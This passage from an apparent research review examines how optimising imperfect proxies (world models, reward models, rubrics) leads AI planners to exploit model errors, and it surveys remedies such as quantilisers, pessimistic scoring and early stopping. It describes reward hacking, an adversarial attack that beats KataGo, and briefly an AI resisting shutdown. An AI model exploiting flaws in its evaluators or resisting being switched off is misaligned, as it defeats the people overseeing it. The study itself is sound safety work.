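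The effect varied widely across the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, and in two of those it failed on none. These rates overstate the net damage because they ignore problems that the planner solves only late in the search. On a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, the final plan failed on 16% of the problems solved earlier, but the overall success rate fell only from 68% to 64%.

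Another measurement shows that the search selects for model error. At round 10 on Wall, when one candidate plan had a lower predicted cost than another, on average 85% of the difference also appeared in their true costs. By round 20, the average was 44%, and the rest of the difference was model error. The variance formula for value plus error predicts this shift, because errors matter more in choosing between the surviving candidates as they become more alike in true quality.

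Some of the bad plans used larger actions than any in the training data, so the researchers tried limiting actions to the training range. On Wall, this lowered the share of lost problems from 52% to 37%. On the cube task, it made no difference, because 97% of the actions were already within the range. The planner had combined ordinary actions into sequences for which the model's predictions were wrong, which a limit on single actions can't prevent.

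The model's errors on Wall came from a mismatch in its training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both, so it underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent. When Tian and colleagues trained it further on corrected positions, the success rate rose from 39% to 82% and the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 5%. The same training with the original positions had little effect, so the gain came from the correction.

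Greater overall accuracy didn't have this effect. For another navigation task, the researchers recalibrated a model, which reduced its prediction error on held-out data from 0.066 to 0.012, but the share of lost problems rose from 7% to 10%. This change is small, but it fits the argument about averages, since held-out data come from the usual distribution of actions and the planner chooses actions outside it.

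Tian and colleagues also found a partial remedy that needs no correct labels. A small network estimates the total movement that would have caused the predicted scenes, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match that estimate. This raised the success rate on Wall to 76%. For planners that rarely lost problems, the check didn't help significantly, and in one case the success rate fell from 67% to 52%. Because the check compares a plan's actions with the scenes predicted for that plan, it can detect an inconsistent prediction but not a wrong goal.

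### Stalls and counterexamples

Longer searches don't always lead to worse plans. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a planner that steers a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. The planner adjusts the robot's actions in small steps, each in the direction that most improves the predicted result. Over the first 10 steps, the distance to the goal after carrying out the plan fell from 25.3 to 23.0, in the units of the model's compressed descriptions. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, so the model's overestimate of the plan nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7, but the plan's quality hardly changed.

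Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model could still tell good plans from bad ones, by having it rank sets of eight plans and comparing the rankings with the actual results. The model picked the best plan 27% of the time for action sequences recorded in the training data, about twice the rate of random guessing, but only 12% of the time for plans that the planner had optimised against it, which is no better than chance. A test on ordinary plans alone would have shown that the model's rankings were useful and missed their failure on the plans the search produced.

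Other planners showed little sign of exploiting their models. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that several planners overestimated their results by nearly the same amount, about 2.1 to 2.2 points at the shortest planning horizon. It found no evidence that adding gradient-based optimisation increased the overestimate compared with random sampling. An overestimate that is the same for every plan does not change which plan ranks highest.

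*Dream-MPC* (2026) found small differences between predicted and actual results on one control task, swinging up a two-part pendulum. According to the paper, this is likely because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned after every step, which lets it correct mistakes before they grow. The test covered only three training runs, and the paper notes that models of other tasks may be less accurate.

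### Optimising against a reward model

An AI can also optimise a learned judgment of real outcomes without predicting them. A reward model scores a language model's answer after it is written, so an error in the score is translation error. This makes reward models a good test of what happens when τ is imperfect.

The classic experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of human judgment. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

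They fitted simple curves to the gold score, measuring optimisation pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model:

- best-of-n selection: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The scores are gains over the original language model. The constant α reflects how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

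By calculus, the gold score under best-of-n selection peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at 20 draws, the whole gain would disappear at roughly 10,000 draws. Under reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears when d is e times as large, which corresponds to about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

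If a better proxy halved β and left α unchanged, the formula for best-of-n selection would put the peak twice as high and at twice the d. In the example, the best number of draws would rise from 20 to about 10,000. Gao and colleagues found that the constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and that larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. But the gold model is a neural network of the same general kind as the proxies, so errors they share would not appear in the curves.

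The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. Removing the reward model therefore doesn't remove the problem, because the preference data are still a proxy for what people want.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern when the reward came from a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the proxy and gold scores rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240, then declined to about 28%, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Both tests used questions from outside the training distribution, where the paper found the most damage.

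*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measured how much the peak gold score rises with more data. It trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 human-style comparisons, optimised against each with up to 8,192 draws, and recorded the best gold score. The peak rose roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to that quantity, 500 times as much data increases the gain by only about 40%. But a plain logarithm fits almost equally well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for the square root), and if the gain is proportional to the logarithm, the same increase in data nearly doubles it. The experiment does not establish how many draws it takes to reach the peak.

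### How often the curve turns

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an earlier analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that use a proxy score to select among a model's answers. In that analysis, more selection can help steadily, help and then hurt, hurt steadily, or hurt and then help, depending on the proxy's errors. In the last case, someone who stopped at the first decline would miss the later gain.

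In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023) estimated how often optimising an imperfect proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They generated many small decision problems, such as moving around a grid, gave each a true reward and a proxy, and optimised the proxy with increasing strength. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on how they generated the problems and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real AI systems.

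They explain this geometrically, representing each way of behaving as a point and the set of possible behaviours as a solid with flat faces. The proxy and the true reward each increase fastest in one direction. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction increases both. When the AI reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face instead. The new direction still raises the proxy, but it may lower the true reward.

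This explains why the same proxy can help at first and do harm later. The limits on what the AI can do matter only once it has optimised enough to reach them. The resource limits in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model have a similar effect.

### A rare weakness in superhuman Go programs

The previous cases involved optimising for the proxy. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker trained instead to find situations that KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, misjudges. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

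The attacker won by drawing KataGo into forming a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups and then surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. People could learn the method and use it without a computer's help. KataGo judges which groups are safe extremely well in normal games, where such rings are rare, but it judges this shape badly.

Letting KataGo search more positions made the attack less reliable but didn't stop it. The attacker still won most games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. More search helps only if it reaches a position that KataGo evaluates correctly. If KataGo misevaluates most of the positions it examines in the same way, the search can keep returning the same answer.

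In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. They trained KataGo on examples of the dangerous positions, trained a program against a series of new attackers, and replaced the usual type of neural network with a different one. Some defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, winning roughly 80% to 90% of their games. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the original ring.

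These results show that a concept can pass an enormous number of ordinary tests and still have a weakness that a targeted search finds. Such a weakness can be hard to remove, even in a game with exact rules and an undisputed winner. The attackers have an opposing goal, so the results don't show that an AI trying to help would end up in positions that expose the weakness. But if a state map had a comparable weakness, an AI with a side goal would have a reason to look for it.

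### Comparing the cases

The table lists the experiments in which the true result stopped improving at a known point.

| Experiment | Form of extra optimisation | Best true result | After further optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker, 10 buckets | Longer solving | Exploitability of 277 after 45 minutes | 305 |
| Poker, 9,000 buckets | Longer solving | Exploitability of 241 within an hour | 289 |
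| Moving through a door | More planning rounds | 56% success after 11 rounds | 39% after 30 rounds, 28% after 60 |
| Robot in a maze | More gradient steps | Distance of 22.8 after 30 steps | 23.4 after 90 steps |
| Medical questions | More training | 31.2% around step 240 | About 28% by step 600 |

The broader tests differed in how often more optimisation hurt. True reward fell in about a fifth of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, and seven of the 13 planners that Tian and colleagues tested often abandoned plans that worked. These figures measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. Researchers are also more likely to study and report cases where something went wrong, so single examples are a poor guide to how common the problem is.

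Where harm occurred, ordinary amounts of optimisation were enough to cause it. The planner for the door task began to get worse after 11 rounds, but the released software runs 30 by default when it makes a single plan. The poker strategies began to get worse within the first hour of solving. In all of these cases, performance declined even as the proxy score kept improving. The losses were mostly moderate, but the tasks also limited how bad the result could be. For example, a failed plan to reach a door counts as one failure, whether the agent stops a little short or ends up in the wrong room.

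Better proxies helped most when they corrected the error the search was exploiting. Correct position labels almost eliminated the lost plans in the door task, and modelling the poker opponent in full stopped exploitability from rising. General improvements gave more mixed results. Larger reward models delayed the decline, but a lower prediction error didn't make the planner in the other navigation task safer. Extra detail in Leduc hold'em sometimes made play worse. In Go, each defence left weaknesses a new search could find.

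## Can limiting the optimisation make an imperfect map good enough?

The AI in the room at 21 degrees does harm because it compares every implementation and picks the highest-scoring one. An AI that searched less, or differently, might do well with the same map. Some researchers expect a well-built agent to limit its optimisation without being told to, while others think designers must impose limits.

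### Do capable agents look for the highest score?

*Embedded Agency* describes arg max, which returns the highest-scoring action, as the simplest model of optimisation and treats most optimisation as a variant of it. Advocates of shard theory, which describes values as many learned influences on decisions, think this model misleads people about agents. They distinguish wanting a good result from wanting a good evaluation. An employee who only wants a good appraisal gains from any trick that fools the manager, so the manager's judgement has to withstand every trick the employee can think of. Such tricks don't help an employee who wants to do the job well, even if their idea of good work is slightly wrong.

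On this view, an AI uses its concept of comfort to guide its search, rather than searching for whatever activates that concept most strongly. It considers a few plans, mostly variations on ones that have worked, and it also chooses what to think about next. If it knows that its estimates are unreliable for strange heat patterns, it can predict that searching all of them would find something that only looks comfortable. It expects little comfort from that search, so it doesn't run it. In much the same way, someone who wants a million pounds doesn't look for the surest way to become convinced that they have it.

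John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* argues instead that powerful AI will apply a great deal of optimisation pressure and imperfect proxies will break down under it, so alignment needs definitions robust enough to withstand that pressure. In the comments, Wentworth adds that Goodhart problems "are about generalization, not approximation". A proxy that is close to the true value everywhere is safe to maximise, as the two-epsilon theorem shows. Problems arise when the proxy is close only in familiar situations, and much of the benefit of a powerful AI would come from plans outside them.

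Wentworth's example of a robust definition involves engineers who want to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio. If they only remove the correlation between the radio signal and the device's internal signals, an eavesdropper may exploit a subtler dependence. If the two have zero mutual information, even the cleverest eavesdropper learns nothing from the radio signal. A commenter objects that nobody can confirm this from finite data, since two fair coins, flipped three times each, can both land heads, heads, tails and so appear related. Another commenter answers that engineers know how their hardware works and can build a thick enough lead wall. This commenter adds that the aim is to build an AI that uses its own abilities to keep the plan on course, so that not every small flaw gets exploited, rather than to contain a hostile AI. Given that answer, the two sides disagree less than they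 first appear to.

Defenders and critics of shard theory still disagree about whether the AI would regard the flaw as a flaw. One example is an AI that has learned to value diamonds, but whose concept of a diamond also covers a fake that is much easier to make. Defenders expect the AI to learn from geologists and jewellers, who will lead it to real diamonds, and see no reason for it to look for the fake. Critics reply that a good planner looks for easy ways to make whatever it counts as a diamond, and that the fake is not a mistake by the AI's own standards. They compare the AI to a person who values saving lives and decides to freeze people's heads so that computers can run their minds later. Nothing in the person's upbringing involved frozen heads, but the plan follows from their values as they understand them.

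The critics seem right about cases where cost matters, because an AI can exploit a gap in the human's model just by comparing prices. Reflection protects an AI against errors that it can recognise by its own standards, so it should help much more with a wrong prediction of comfort, which the AI can check against its low-level model, than with a wrong idea of what comfort is. Still, as shard theory holds, nobody has to build an AI that maximises a fixed score over every plan it can imagine.

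An experiment could help separate the two views. Researchers would train agents whose concept has a known flaw, make the flaw profitable to exploit, and gradually increase the agents' planning time. The critics' view predicts that the agents will exploit the flaw more often as planning time grows, even if they can reason about their own reasoning. Shard theory predicts no such rise. Telling some of the agents about the flaw would also show whether they treat it as an error to correct or as part of what they want. Tests of planners by Tian and colleagues don't settle the question, because the planners' code explicitly minimises a predicted cost, and both sides expect that kind of search to find errors.

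Even without such evidence, *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, because developers can't reliably implement an intended goal in an AI however well they specify it. Several methods offer such a limit.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor proposed one way to limit optimisation, the quantiliser, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the need for it with an AI that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

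A quantiliser starts from a baseline distribution of actions that people trust, such as the plans heating engineers usually draw up. It ranks the actions by proxy score and draws one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the baseline probabilities. When q is 1, it imitates the baseline, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an exact definition that covers ties. Let b(i) be the baseline probability of action i, and let M be the lowest score that the baseline exceeds with probability at most q. Each action scoring above M gets probability b(i)/q. Actions scoring exactly M share the remaining probability in proportion to b(i), and actions scoring below M get none.

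The guarantee follows quickly. The actions that score M or more have a total baseline probability of at least q, so the tied actions never need more than b(i)/q each to use up the remaining probability. Every action therefore has a probability p(i) of at most b(i)/q. If h(i) is the harm that action i does, and h is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ p(i) h(i) ≤ (1/q) × Σ b(i) h(i).

The right-hand side is the baseline's expected harm divided by q. This is the earlier probability-ratio bound with R = 1/q, and it holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

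No other rule with the same guarantee as a quantiliser achieves a higher expected proxy score. All the harm might lie in a single action, so any such rule must keep every p(i) at or below b(i)/q. A quantiliser achieves the highest expected score within those limits by filling the best-scoring actions up to their limits first.

In the original room, superheating one corner has a baseline probability of 1%, so with q = 0.1 the quantiliser chooses it 10% of the time. The expected error is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09, and the bound is 0.199 ÷ 0.1 = 1.99. The expected true net value is 4.11, far better than the maximiser's −3 but worse than the 4.82 of a random choice. The other 99 implementations are equally good, so selection brings no benefit and only makes the corner more likely.

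Selection helps when some good actions are better than the others. Suppose that nine of the 99 even-heating implementations use heat pumps that cost 1 instead of 5, and that superheating the corner costs 0.5. The heat pumps then have a predicted net score of 9 and a true net value of 8.9, while superheating the corner has a predicted net score of 9.5 and a true net value of −0.5.

| q | Chance of choosing the corner | Expected error | Bound on error | Expected true net value |
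|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 1% | 0.199 | 0.199 | 5.21 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.298 | 0.398 | 5.51 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.09 | 1.99 | 7.96 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 2.08 | 3.98 | 7.02 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 5.05 | 9.95 | 4.20 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 10 | 19.9 | −0.50 |

The best result comes at q = 0.1, where the heat pumps and the corner exactly fill the top fraction. Nobody could identify this value in advance without knowing how many good implementations there are.

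The guarantee holds even if the AI sees the context before it acts. In the building with 100 heating ducts, a maximiser used the blocked duct every morning because it was slightly cheaper. If the baseline picks ducts at random, without regard to blockages, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 uses the blocked duct on 10% of mornings. The expected error is 1, which equals the bound.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent whose observed reward is wrong in some states. The agent wanders until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose δ is 0.9 and 1,000 states meet it, of which at most 10 are corrupt. The agent then has at least a 99% chance of picking an uncorrupted state, so if rewards are never negative, its expected true reward is at least 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. This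 bound holds wherever the corrupt states are, because the agent chooses at random. Other kinds of randomness don't give comparable bounds. For example, an epsilon-greedy agent takes the best-looking option except for an occasional random choice, so it will usually sit in a corrupt state if that state has the highest observed reward.

A quantiliser's safety depends on its baseline. If one in 1,000 of the engineers' plans would burn the building down, setting q to 0.01 could raise the risk to 10%. The method also works poorly when good plans are very rare. If only one baseline plan in a billion would cure a disease, q has to be about a billionth for the AI to find it reliably, and the guarantee then only limits harm to a billion times the baseline's.

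Applying the method to each step of a plan weakens the guarantee quickly. With q = 0.1 at each of ten steps, the AI can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as it is under the baseline, so it has to quantilise whole plans instead. The proof also assumes that an action is no more harmful when the AI takes it than when someone in the baseline does. That may not hold if, for example, an engineer's plan is safe only because the engineer would have stayed to watch the boiler.

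### Pessimistic scoring

A quantiliser treats all actions in the top fraction alike, even if people know that the map is less reliable for some of them. Pessimistic scoring uses that knowledge. Suppose that for each action i, the proxy score P(i) is within B(i) of the true value V(i). The AI then maximises the lower bound P(i) − B(i) instead of P(i). If î is the action it chooses and i* is the best action,

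V(î) ≥ P(î) − B(î) ≥ P(i*) − B(i*) ≥ V(i*) − 2B(i*).

The middle step holds because the AI preferred î, and the outer steps hold because B limits the error. The regret is therefore at most 2B(i*). Unlike the two-epsilon theorem, which depends on the largest error anywhere, this result depends only on how well people understand the best action. Huge errors elsewhere don't affect the bound as long as B is at least as large as those errors.

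In the room with heat pumps, correct values of B are 0.1 for even heating and 10 for the corner. The lower bounds are then 8.9 for a heat pump and −0.5 for the corner, so the AI picks a heat pump. If the engineers wrongly set B to 0.1 for every implementation, all the scores fall by the same amount, and the AI still picks the corner.

They could be cautious and assume an error of up to 10 for anything untested. But if they have tested only ordinary heaters, a heat pump has a lower bound of 9 − 10 = −1, below the 4.9 for an ordinary heater, so the AI picks the ordinary heater and gives up 4 units of value. This pessimism penalises new ideas whether they are good or bad.

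Karwowski and colleagues derive a pessimistic score without a separate error bound for each action. In their geometric picture, where behaviours are points and rewards are directions, they assume that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. An angle of zero means that both rank all behaviours in the same order. Suppose a behaviour's point lies a distance a along the proxy's direction and a distance s to the side of it. With θ below 90 degrees, the behaviour with the best worst case, over all true rewards of a fixed size within the angle, is the one that maximises

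a − s × tan θ.

The sideways distance counts against the behaviour because the true reward might point the opposite way. Suppose one behaviour has a = 10 and s = 8, and a more cautious one has a = 8 and s = 2. The first scores higher at 10 degrees, by about 8.6 to 7.6, but the cautious one scores higher at 30 degrees, by about 6.8 to 5.4. The score has no local peaks that could trap a search below the best value, so in principle it is practical to optimise.

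Another way to be pessimistic is to use several proxies and require good results on all of them. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that a set of proxies can still miss features that nobody can measure.

An estimated lower bound is also a proxy. If it is too high for a few unfamiliar actions, an AI that maximises it has the same reason to choose them as one that maximises the original score. Pessimistic scoring requires knowing where our estimates are unreliable instead of knowing the true value of each action. That is often easier, but we still have to get it right for every action the AI can find.

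### Stopping early

An AI that improves its behaviour gradually can also stop before it reaches the highest proxy score. The difficulty is choosing when. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule from the same angle θ. At each step, they divide the gain in proxy reward by the distance that the behaviour moved. The AI stops as soon as

gain in proxy reward per unit of distance < sin θ × the largest possible gain per unit of distance.

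The reason is geometric. If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, it achieves a fraction cos φ of the largest possible gain. The true reward could point up to θ further away. When φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, the step could lower the true reward, and this happens exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ. At θ = 30 degrees, the AI must stop once its steps achieve less than half of the largest possible gain. (The paper's pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round.)

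When an AI always moves in the direction of steepest improvement, the gain per unit of distance can only decline, so once one step fails the test, all later steps fail too. The stopping point therefore has the best worst case of any point on the path. With other methods, the rule may stop at a less favourable point, but it still prevents true reward from falling.

In the room with heat pumps, the angle between true value and proxy is about 46 degrees. Suppose the engineers know that it is at most 50, and the AI starts by choosing among the 100 implementations at random. It first moves probability away from the ordinary heaters, achieving the largest possible gain. When the ordinary heaters have no probability left, the heat pumps have 89% and the corner has 11%. The AI can now raise its score only by moving probability from the heat pumps to the corner, which achieves about 4% of the largest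 possible gain. The rule requires sin 50°, or 77%, so the AI stops. The expected true net value is 7.86. Choosing a heat pump every time would have given 8.9, and optimising to the end would have given −0.5.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on the simulated decision problems in which full optimisation had lowered the true reward about a fifth of the time. The rule prevented the fall in every case, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of problem, with smaller losses when θ was small. It loses this reward because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could fall, although most would still rise.

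If the true angle is larger than θ, the AI may do as badly as one that never stops optimising. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward. Both methods are reasonable for small decision problems, but the angle depends on rewards in every state, including states no expert has seen.

Neth examines a looser version called "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can, let the AI optimise it, and stop when things get worse. Then they try to improve the proxy and start again. They only need to notice whether true value is rising or falling, not measure it. Neth warns that this can be hard, because the damage may come late or be caused by an unrelated disaster, and that an AI might resist being switched off. The method also doesn't guarantee any improvement, since value can fall from the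 start.

Whether fully optimising an incomplete proxy leaves people better off than before depends on where the world starts. In Neth's example, people value the sum of happiness, x, and beauty, y, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20. The proxy includes only happiness, so full optimisation drives beauty to zero and happiness to about 4.25. This raises the total from 4 to 4.25 if both start at 2, but lowers it from 6 to 4.25 if both start at 3. Neth proves more generally that optimising an incomplete proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now if some omitted feature isn't yet at its minimum and every feasible state that minimises it is worse than the present.

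People could also keep changing the proxy instead of stopping. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can lead to the best possible state if the proxy always includes the features that add the most and the least value for the resources they use, and the AI holds all the other features constant. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every feature, and they usually need a proxy because the features are hard to measure.

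### Allowing only tested interventions

Tests say little about actions that nobody has tried, but this matters less if the AI can't take those actions. Suppose people allow only a set K of interventions, and they know that the map's error is at most ε for each of them. Applying the two-epsilon theorem within K gives

regret ≤ (value of the best action − value of the best action in K) + 2ε.

The bracket is the loss caused by the restriction, and it can be small if good actions are common. Suppose engineers try 30 of the 100 implementations in the room with heat pumps, measure the occupant's actual comfort, and permit only those for which the map is off by no more than 0.1. The 30 include at least one of the nine heat pumps about 97% of the time, and the AI then achieves the full 8.9. The AI is never permitted to use the corner, because the engineers either didn't try it or found that it failed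 the test.

If only one plan in a billion is good, 30 tests would almost certainly find none. The guarantee also requires that the measured errors still apply when the AI acts. For example, a heater tested in October may fail in January. Combinations of approved actions also need their own tests.

Testing can also do harm, because people may be exposed to the conditions being tested. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) describes an agent that learns about new actions without crossing a safety limit. It starts with one action known to be safe, with some margin Γ to spare. It repeats this action until its uncertainty about the action is at most a third of the margin confirmed so far. It then tries mixtures of the safe action and a more promising one, giving the promising one only as much weight as a pessimistic estimate allows.

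Caution sacrifices more reward when the safety margin Γ is small. If the safe action falls short of the best permitted one by Δ, the regret of each new trial is at most 6 + 9Δ/Γ times the remaining uncertainty about the action. With Δ = 4, the multiplier is 24 for a margin of 2 but 186 for a margin of 0.2. The agent estimates rewards with quantum algorithms, but the safety rule only needs estimates with reliable error margins. The rule depends much more on effects being linear, so that a half-and-half mixture has an effect halfway between those of its parts. This assumption fails when an effect changes abruptly at a threshold, as when a pipe bursts at zero degrees.

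### Screening with the coarse model

If a good simulation exists, people can test dangerous actions without hurting anyone, but running every option may take too long. Dyer and colleagues use the high-level model to shorten the list. Their bandit algorithm, AT-UCB, works in three steps:

1. Try every high-level option equally often in the coarse model and average the rewards.
2. Discard each option whose average is more than 2(e + s) below the best, where e is the consistency error and s is the reward discrepancy, both in the worst case.
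3. Test every low-level implementation of the remaining options in the fine model, using a standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound).

UCB repeatedly picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the action's average reward so far plus an allowance for uncertainty. It therefore tries neglected actions occasionally but soon picks mostly good ones.

By the bound described earlier, this margin is wide enough to keep the best action's counterpart if the averages are accurate. If e + s is 0.5 and the coarse model predicts rewards of 10, 9.2 and 7, the algorithm drops only the last option. For the original room, e + s is at least 4.95, so the margin is at least 9.9 on a comfort scale that runs from 0 to 10, and the algorithm discards almost nothing. However, it chooses among implementations by testing them in the fine model, so it tries the superheated corner, observes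 a net reward of −3 and soon abandons it.

Dyer and colleagues prove that the total expected regret over n rounds in the fine model is at most

n′C + Σ (3Δₐ + 16 log n ÷ Δₐ) + 2Δ_max.

Here n′ is the number of trials in the coarse model and C is the cost of each. Δₐ is how far action a falls short of the best action, and the sum covers the surviving actions that aren't optimal. The last term, twice the largest shortfall, covers the small chance that screening goes wrong. Suppose n is a million and there are 1,000 actions, all but one of which fall short by 1. Without screening, the sum is about 224,000. If screening leaves 50 actions, including the best, the sum is about 11,000.

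The test case for the algorithm is a simulated epidemic. The fine model has ten regions of 100 people, a tenth of whom are infected at the start. People who recover can catch the disease again, and it spreads more easily in some regions than in others. The learner chooses one region to lock down for 40% of the simulated period, and its reward is the negative of the number of infections counted over time. The coarse model merges the regions into four communities of 50 simulated people and uses time steps four times as long.

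The learner had 20 trials in the coarse model and 100 in the fine one, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times with a range of margins. With a narrow margin, AT-UCB had lower regret than UCB alone. The advantage shrank as the margin grew, because more poor options remained.

This case was favourable because the coarse model gave its top rank to the community containing the best region. The coarse rewards also varied little, so even a very narrow margin rarely excluded that community. The experiment doesn't show how badly a narrow margin would perform if the coarse model ranked the communities wrongly. The theorem covers that case only if the learner uses the full 2(e + s), which it has to know in advance. Dyer and colleagues suggest asking an expert for an upper limit, but acknowledge that this may be unrealistic when the models are hard to interpret. The theorem also requires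 enough coarse trials, and the number needed depends on gaps between rewards that the learner doesn't yet know.

The fine model must also return the true reward. In the epidemic example, it counts infections, so the learner eventually discovers any option that the coarse model overrated. An AI that pursues comfort, however, receives only the value that its state map assigns to each simulated outcome. If the map labels an unconscious occupant as comfortable, every test in the fine model contains the same error, and UCB settles on the action that exploits it.
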